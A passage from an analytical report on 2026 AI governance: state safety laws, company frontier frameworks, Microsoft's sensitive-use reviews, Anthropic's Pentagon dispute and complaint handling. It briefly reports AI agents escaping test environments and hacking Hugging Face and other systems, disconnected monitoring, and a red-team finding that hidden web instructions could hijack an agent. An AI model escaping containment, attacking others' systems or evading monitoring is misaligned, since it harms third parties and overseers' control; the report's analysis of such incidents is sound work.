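| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

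All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) confirmed the Illinois fines after the governor signed the law. The European figure comes from *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026).

The state fines are small for companies this large. For a developer that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would equal about 11 days of sales. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main fines, so a user or campaign group that spots a violation can do little more than complain publicly.

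### Which incidents a company must report

The states' reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which all three define in almost the same words. The term covers death or injury resulting from the theft or alteration of a model or from loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

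It is unclear whether this definition covers the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026. If nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion, only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents attacked another company's systems but did not deceive OpenAI, or that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The state could dispute both points. It is odd that a law on dangerous AI leaves any doubt about whether a developer must report an attack by its models on another company.

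OpenAI has since asked California to fill part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. An expert told Fortune that a stricter law could also hinder OpenAI's competitors and improve its standing with regulators and investors after the break-in. Even if so, the amendment addresses a real weakness in the law.

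### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises instead. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, as voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

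The Accord would bring in outside auditors at least a year before Illinois requires them. But it is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks its promise to the president without breaking the law. Under the Accord, companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may begin work without an agreed standard for what they are checking.

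### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. The document serves as the company's framework under that law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI calls the duties the document covers "baseline legal requirements".

OpenAI's main example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in different cities over a year, the deaths would probably count as separate incidents and so fall outside this example. For harm to count under the California law, the model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

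California's law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but OpenAI's example leaves out injuries, so an attack that put 200 people in hospital and killed nobody would meet only the legal definition. This probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that its "systemic" risks include everything the California law calls catastrophic. But someone who read only OpenAI's threshold would think the company's duties were narrower than they are.

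OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of capability for each of three dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model in the top tier for hacking can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, which is close to the Critical ability that slowed the release of Astra. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures rather than a fixed set of safeguards for each tier, and it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The fourth danger, harmful manipulation, has no tiers yet. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

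OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This requirement may affect how staff make decisions. Writing down those conditions in advance is good practice in an ethics review, but it also creates a record that a plaintiff could request in discovery, so the company's lawyers will probably read the document closely before anyone signs it.

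The legal department has more influence over this document than over the Preparedness Framework. Safety staff, including the Safety Advisory Group and the head of preparedness, can propose changes, and so can the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. The legal department then oversees the process and decides which updates the document needs. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but OpenAI does not say whether the committee can reject them.

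OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. For this assessment, the legal department considers factors such as new laws, new model abilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The company promises to write a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code, but it makes no equivalent promise for California.

OpenAI divides responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of the models in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, so European regulators have an Irish company and its board to deal with. However, OpenAI doesn't describe any step at which these directors could keep a model off the European market. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases,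 and that framework leaves the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The Irish directors could therefore be responsible for a release decision made in San Francisco.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Explain how OpenAI meets its legal duties |
| Scope | Capabilities that OpenAI chooses to track, including during development at the Critical level | Models that the laws cover, mainly after external release, plus some risks from internal use |
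| Owner | Safety Advisory Group reviews changes | Legal department oversees changes; the safety committee and the Irish board receive material ones |
| Consequences of breach | Mainly criticism, though a misleading statement about it could bring a fine | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in the EU, possible fines under the AI Act |

OpenAI may not be able to rely fully on this division. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework also fits that description. California's attorney general could argue that OpenAI must comply with both documents, especially since the legal one relies on the voluntary one to explain who makes decisions. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk, in any document.

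### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic separated its compliance document from its voluntary one earlier, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework before SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so the compliance framework is broader in this respect.

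Google does not appear to have published a separate compliance document. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, the latest being version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. With a single document, outsiders don't have to work out which of the company's promises are legally enforceable.

But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains exceptions that would make it difficult to prove that Google had broken its own rules. It lets Google judge a dangerous model's remaining risk acceptable partly because similar models are already public and have few safeguards. Google may also use weaker security than the framework recommends if it considers the level adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. For risks of misuse, the framework requires Google to test whether the remaining risk is acceptable only before external release,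 not for internal use.

### Whether enforceable promises make companies promise less

SB 53 allows a fine when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". One objection is that this rewards vague writing. Suppose one company promises to run five named tests before every release, another promises "appropriate testing", and both skip one of the five. The first has clearly broken the law, while the second can argue that four tests were appropriate. At the next annual review, the first company's lawyers will have a good reason to recommend the second company's wording, even if their safety staff want to keep all five tests.

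Supporters of enforcement reply that a promise is worth little if the company can drop it once it becomes expensive. For example, nobody could make Anthropic keep its 2023 promise to pause. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would stop companies from abandoning their transparency practices "quietly".

SB 53 allows a company to promise less than before if it publishes its new text and a justification. Anthropic openly rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and gave a long explanation. Even if the policy had been its legal framework, the law would have required little more than that.

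Anthropic's argument about competitors explains the rewrite better than fear of fines does. Despite the timing, fines were probably not the main reason, because Anthropic had already moved its legal duties into the compliance framework. Dropping a promise from the voluntary policy therefore did little to reduce its exposure.

OpenAI's documents give the objection more support. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with High hacking ability can trigger specific safeguards against misalignment. The Frontier Governance Framework promises only "appropriate" measures. OpenAI kept the stricter rule but left it out of the document it presents as its legal framework. The promises that a regulator can most easily enforce are therefore vaguer, although the company's promises as a whole did not shrink.

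Other changes, however, expanded what the documents cover. Google's version 3.1 added a set of lower thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", to catch significant risks before they become severe. OpenAI's legal document covers manipulation, which the company had removed from the Preparedness Framework. Companies were also giving themselves exceptions before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Meta's "uniquely enable" test dates from February 2025, and in April OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements. Competition alone can evidently produce cautious wording. So far the laws seem to have widened the list of dangers that companies must discuss, while encouraging them to keep their most specific promises in voluntary documents. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only three companies and less than a year of evidence.

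### The alleged breaches

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise that a company wrote for itself. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, based its complaint on the model's High rating for hacking. OpenAI reads the promise as applying only to models that can also act alone over long periods. It told Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous", and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

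OpenAI wrote the rule, found it unclear, and published its preferred reading along with the product the rule was supposed to govern. It may have been right about what the rule originally meant. But a rule constrains a company only loosely if the company can settle the rule's ambiguities when it releases a product, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading was correct to win a fine.

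The case also shows how enforcement could discourage caution. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was treating the model as High despite having no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Without that decision, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker complaint. A company that expects to be sued over its precautionary ratings may wait for firmer evidence before rating a model as High.

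After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented these same protections against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general told the company in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law. They cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from evaluations. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on November 16, claiming that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

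These are allegations, and as of early December 2026 no court or regulator is known to have confirmed a breach of SB 53. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web (2026) reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

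Promises can bind a company even when they are not legally enforceable. OpenAI slowed Astra after applying a threshold from its voluntary framework, and Anthropic delayed training its next model without any known legal order to do so. The attorneys general's letter also suggests that voluntary promises can have legal consequences, since consumer protection law generally forbids companies to mislead customers about what they do. Enforcement matters most when a company would rather not keep its word, and there is no known judgment in such a case under SB 53 yet.

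Much of the difficulty arises because each company writes the rules it can be fined for breaking. If a regulator set the same tests for everyone, a company would gain nothing by describing its own tests vaguely, and a careful developer would worry less about competitors skipping tests. But the regulator would have to revise the tests every few months to keep up with new models, which legislatures rarely manage. New York's new office could respond faster, but its clearest power is to demand more reporting and publication, and it would probably need broader authority to decide which safeguards a model must have.

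## Review of sensitive products, uses and customers

Safety frameworks, and the laws that refer to them, mainly concern a company's most capable models. Companies use separate reviews of products, uses and customers to decide questions such as whether a hospital may use an ordinary model to rank patients, or whether an army may use one to sort through recorded phone calls. Microsoft has described its own reviews in unusual detail.

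### How Microsoft reviews a product

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard for 2026. In its latest transparency report, Microsoft says the new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds, including systems made for a single customer. The Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft puts into use, for its own staff or on its websites. Some requirements apply to every product of a given type, and others only to particular situations, such as software agents that act on a user's behalf. Microsoft can therefore add rules for a new danger without rewriting the whole Standard.

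A product team starts its impact assessment by determining what the system is and which of its uses need extra work. It then identifies the risks, tests for them and adds safeguards. Under the Deployer Chapter, the team has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, and record the remaining risk and its reason for going ahead anyway. The written reason matters most to an ethics reviewer, who can tell from it whether the team weighed a harm or missed it.

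Microsoft sends sensitive uses, including foreseeable misuse, to its Office of Responsible AI. It gives an example for each of the three triggers. A system that decides who gets priority for healthcare could affect people's legal status or life opportunities. A factory safety alarm could lead to workers being injured if it failed. Cameras that analyze people in public spaces could restrict human rights by interfering with the right to assemble.

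None of these triggers depends on whether the use is legal. A product that meets one of them can still go ahead, usually with conditions, but under the Deployer Chapter, Microsoft does not allow restricted uses at all.

Some of the restricted uses come directly from legislation. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company prepared for the first bans in the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025. Microsoft surveyed its engineering teams to find existing products that might break the rules and created new restricted uses to match the bans. It also gave sales staff guidance against marketing general-purpose tools for banned purposes, and its code of conduct for customers now forbids social scoring. The Office of Responsible AI both advises teams on legal requirements and runs the sensitive use reviews. Combining these roles is efficient, but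 it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Microsoft would have refused a particular use without the law.

### What the case numbers show

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft did nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. It also handled more than 450 sensitive use cases, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has received since 2019. Over 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

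These figures count the cases that entered the process but don't show their outcomes, such as how many of the 450 Microsoft refused. The case studies are more informative about how a review changes a product, but they all describe products that Microsoft went on to release.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and carries out other office tasks. It qualified for a sensitive use review because it can act for the user. Reviewers worked with Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, and identified several risks, including that instructions hidden in a web page could hijack the agent. The product team made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Cowork also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Managers can usually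 make such evaluations lawfully, so this refusal is an ethical limit as well as a safety measure. Microsoft does not say which safeguards the reviewers demanded and which the product team had planned anyway.

In the review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own records, staff worried that users would leave out important details. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. Microsoft first released it in May 2026 to a limited group of American adults.

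The California police department's request for facial recognition remains a clearer example of a review that led Microsoft to refuse. The company has also disclosed that, in the weeks after October 7, 2023, it denied some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help and approved others to help rescue hostages. It has not given reasons for the individual decisions or said that the sensitive use team made them.

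### Reviews at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. It promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. A responsible innovation team assessed each project first, senior experts advised, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases. In December 2018, Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had also turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because of concerns about racial and gender bias.

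In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of uses it would not pursue. The principles now call for human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A reviewer can still argue that a weapons project conflicts with Google's principles, but can no longer settle the matter by citing a ban.

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for users and customers but disclose much less about how their staff decide difficult cases. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of product changes, and Meta said people would still handle new and complex issues. Meta's leaked chatbot rules show more about what its staff decided to allow and prohibit than its published policies do. Anthropic's usage policy requires extra precautions, such as review by a qualified professional, when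 customers use Claude for certain legal, medical or financial purposes. Anthropic also negotiates different terms for some government customers, and such terms later became the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's advisers and sexual content

OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its eight members are researchers and clinicians who work on subjects such as mental health and children's use of technology. They advise the company, which said it remained responsible for its own decisions. On the day OpenAI announced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

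The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had unanimously opposed the plan at a January meeting, fearing that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access. OpenAI had by then postponed the feature, and later in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI has not published the council's advice, so the account of the meeting depends on the Journal's sources.

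The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but there is no good evidence that their advice decided it. OpenAI was also having trouble estimating users' ages reliably, which was a legal risk as well as a danger to children. Erotica for adults is lawful in many places where OpenAI operates, so the worry about dependence was an ethical objection that a legal review could easily have missed. It is also discouraging that the chief executive announced the feature publicly before the council could advise on it.

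### The Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025, employees, shareholders and members of the public raised concerns about how the Israeli military was using Microsoft's products in Gaza. Microsoft's lawyers directed an internal review, and an outside law firm did further fact-finding. Microsoft found no evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, according to a shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic peace and justice group.

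On August 6, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The recordings allegedly covered millions of calls a day, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). GeekWire identifies the customer as Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft announced a second review nine days after the story and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it.

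The investigators had to apply two principles that were hard to reconcile: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation. They therefore never opened the recordings and instead searched Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

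In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees on September 25 that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. He thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

Smith based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. He did not accuse the ministry of breaking any law. Enforcing the ban was both a contractual and an ethical decision, because Microsoft had chosen to put it in its contracts and, according to Smith, had applied the principle behind it in every country for more than two decades.

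Cutting off the unit may have had little practical effect. It probably did not stop the alleged surveillance, though it ended Microsoft's part in it. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI tools such as translation.

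### Trusted Technology Review and the later measures

In November 2025, Microsoft added a section called "Trusted Technology Review" to the internal portal where employees already reported workplace misconduct and legal concerns. Employees can use it to report suspected violations of the company's policies on developing and deploying technology, and can do so anonymously. A dedicated group follows up and sends the information to the appropriate team, and Microsoft's ban on retaliation applies.

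The channel addresses a weakness in the earlier reviews, because an engineer who helped a customer design a storage system may know what it is for even though investigators cannot open the files. But Microsoft invites reports about violations of its policies, so the channel is less suitable for an employee who believes that a policy itself permits something wrong.

Microsoft announced further measures on June 4, 2026, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) in the Guardian. The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies as conflicts and projects change, and better training for employees on acceptable use and when to raise a concern. It is also examining how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments, presumably because a clearance can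 prevent an employee from telling Microsoft what a customer is doing.

The review before signing is probably the most valuable of these measures, because Microsoft can ask questions and set conditions at that stage, whereas afterwards its privacy commitments prevent it from checking the content. But Microsoft has not published the criteria for the new review or said who can stop a contract.

Critics wanted much more detail about the investigation's findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* noted that nobody had examined the data and that the summary did not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel. EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in a letter of May 7, 2026, asking Microsoft to release the findings. Reports soon followed that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business, and EFF objected that the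 public had to guess whether the investigation was the reason.

Lawyers directed both investigations, so Microsoft can probably assert attorney-client privilege over much of what they wrote. A company facing possible lawsuits has good reasons to organize an inquiry this way. But if the purpose is to learn whether the company contributed to a serious wrong, the people affected have a strong claim to see the findings, and a short summary does little to satisfy that claim.

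Some investors have also asked for a public assessment of how well Microsoft checks customers for human rights abuses. The request received 26.34% of votes at the company's 2025 annual meeting, Microsoft reported. Shareholders were due to vote on another version on December 8, 2026. The new version's backers held more than $300 million in shares, almost four times as much as the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

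### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began as a disagreement over contract terms. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

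Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

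In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two prohibitions, one concerning autonomous warfare and the other surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address".

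The first argument is about engineering, and better models might eventually resolve it. A promise to obey the law cannot resolve the second, which is about a gap in the law. Suppose an agency may lawfully obtain a person's location history, purchases and public posts. An analyst could compile a profile of one person in a day, while a model could compile profiles of millions of people. Each step might still be lawful even if legislators had never considered the result.

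Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on January 9, 2026, that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as dangerous to national security and the other as essential to it.

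Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. No American company had publicly received such a designation before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The designation comes from laws meant to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars.

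### The government's case and the rulings

The government argued that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its opinions. The Justice Department said that if a supplier forbids certain uses, commanders may be unsure what they can do with the system, and the system could stop working during an operation. Commanders do have reason to avoid a system whose maker might object during a mission. However, Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

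The Pentagon used two different laws for its designations, so Anthropic brought two cases. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the ruling "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

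On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Its risk assessment had relied on Anthropic having secret access to Claude inside military systems, but by then nobody disputed that it had none. Lin also confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

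The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing authorized tasks, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A developer's lack of access to a deployed model does not fully remove this concern, because the developer could presumably train the next version to refuse more.

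The appeals court's reasoning also matters to other companies that set ethical limits. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". On that reading, a company that restricts its model out of conscience could fall under the same law as a saboteur. Anthropic argues that this would expose every government contractor to the same treatment. On October 13, it asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

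Congress could settle part of the dispute. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defense bill contained language forbidding the government to designate an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Until a law or a higher court prohibits such designations, a company's lawyers have to treat an ethical limit on government use as a legal risk.

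### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of February 27, hours after Trump's order, and later published part of it. The contract allows use of OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The company says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen them. It also says it keeps control of its own technical safeguards.

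According to an April 2026 report in The Information, Google's agreement for classified work allows its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

OpenAI and Google mention the same dangers as Anthropic did, but their terms differ from Anthropic's on uses that are lawful but that the developer thinks are wrong. No American law bans autonomous weapons outright, and the Pentagon's directive on them calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A clause that forbids such weapons only where existing rules require human control therefore allows any that those rules allow. Anthropic's clause would have prohibited lethal autonomous warfare even where it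 was lawful.

In practice, the gap may be narrower than the wording suggests. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits, while OpenAI's technical safeguards might stop some uses that its contract allows. A strict promise that nobody can check may protect people less than a weaker one with working controls, but the strict promise gives the company a clear reason to end the contract if it learns of a breach.

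### Who should set the limits

The Trump administration argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a few suppliers could gain considerable influence over defense policy if each imposed its own conditions. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

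Declining to sell something is different from deciding how the army fights. The Pentagon could have replaced Claude with a competitor's model, and Hegseth said others were available. The argument that Anthropic was making military decisions would be stronger if the company were the only possible supplier, or if it had agreed to the terms and then interfered with an operation. Elected governments also act through laws, and Congress had not required AI companies to accept every lawful use, a requirement Hegseth had set in a memorandum.

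Smith made a similar point about the role of companies at the start of his message about the Israeli ministry: "Microsoft is not a government or a country." He concluded that Microsoft, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. Israel also has an elected government, and if Microsoft had promised its defense ministry "any lawful use", it would have needed to show that the surveillance was illegal before cutting off the unit. Instead, it had to show only that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

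Microsoft's rule also protects more people than Anthropic's did. It covers civilians everywhere, while Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, and Anthropic's Pentagon policy allowed some intelligence collection. If an American agency had used Claude to sort through millions of foreigners' phone calls, Anthropic's two prohibitions might not have applied.

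## How companies handle concerns from users and outsiders

Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit after a newspaper reported information that the company's own staff had not found. Most people who object to an AI product complain without the help of press coverage, by pressing a thumbs-down button, writing to customer support, filling in a form or appealing against a ban. Companies explain fairly well how to send a complaint but publish very little about what happens as a result.

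### What happens to a complaint at OpenAI

A ChatGPT user who objects to an answer can tap the thumbs-down button and select "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form for reporting conversations, shared links and user-built chatbots that may break its terms of use or the law.

According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, staff closed reports without further action when they found no violation of the law or the terms of use. That standard works for a scam or a stolen photograph, but it works badly for an ethical objection to the chatbot itself, because the terms mainly govern what users do. Suppose a man reports that ChatGPT keeps agreeing with his sister that all her friends are against her. Its answers might not break any law or term of use. His complaint is that a rule is missing, and the reporting form has no obvious place for that.

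A more serious complaint can become an "incident". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework outlines an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the company has not published in full. Under the plan, OpenAI can detect incidents through support tickets and reporting forms, as well as automated monitoring, warnings from employees, and contact from regulators or the press. If a father writes to support that ChatGPT helped his daughter hide an eating disorder, staff decide whether his report describes an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. A response team then looks for the cause, works out how far the problem extends and contains it if necessary. Afterwards, OpenAI makes longer-term fixes and may write a review of what went wrong. It also checks whether it must report the incident to an authority, within the deadlines set by state and European laws.

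A ticket goes through the later steps only if staff first classify it as an incident. OpenAI doesn't say in the framework how it defines an AI safety incident or how quickly staff must assess one. It also doesn't describe a step for replying to the father.

| Channel at OpenAI | What it suits | What the sender can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | A bad or unsafe answer | No promised reply; OpenAI may use the rating in training |
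| Support ticket | Almost anything | For EU users, an AI chat is the main point of contact |
| Reporting form | Content that breaks the law or OpenAI's terms | News of any action taken, "as appropriate" |
| Account appeal | A ban or other penalty | Reversal if the appeal succeeds |
| Safety bounty | A flaw that researchers can reproduce | Assessment by a specialist team and possibly payment |
| Regulator or press | Harm that the company has missed or ignored | No set procedure for the person who raised it |

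One small test suggests that reports sent through a company's reporting form can go unanswered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. The chatbot produced fictional suicide notes and a five-day plan for eating about 500 calories a day. The researchers reported the 20 worst answers to OpenAI on September 17, 2025. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, they received one reply in two weeks, and it did not identify the report it was answering.

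The test used one account and one type of complaint, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without telling the sender. In some cases, the researchers had also told the chatbot that the material was for a presentation. But a real child's report would have looked much the same to OpenAI, and a child who gets no reply has little reason to report again.

In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" but makes no firm promise about timing. It also warns that people who misuse the complaints process may face penalties.

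### Appeals against bans

The best published numbers cover people a company has accused of breaking its rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in that period as in the previous six months, when it banned 1.45 million.

About 10.6% of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026, assuming that Anthropic decided most of them in the period when it received them. The rate used to be much lower. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, a success rate of about 4%. For the first half of 2025, its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals, about 1,000 (3%) of which succeeded.

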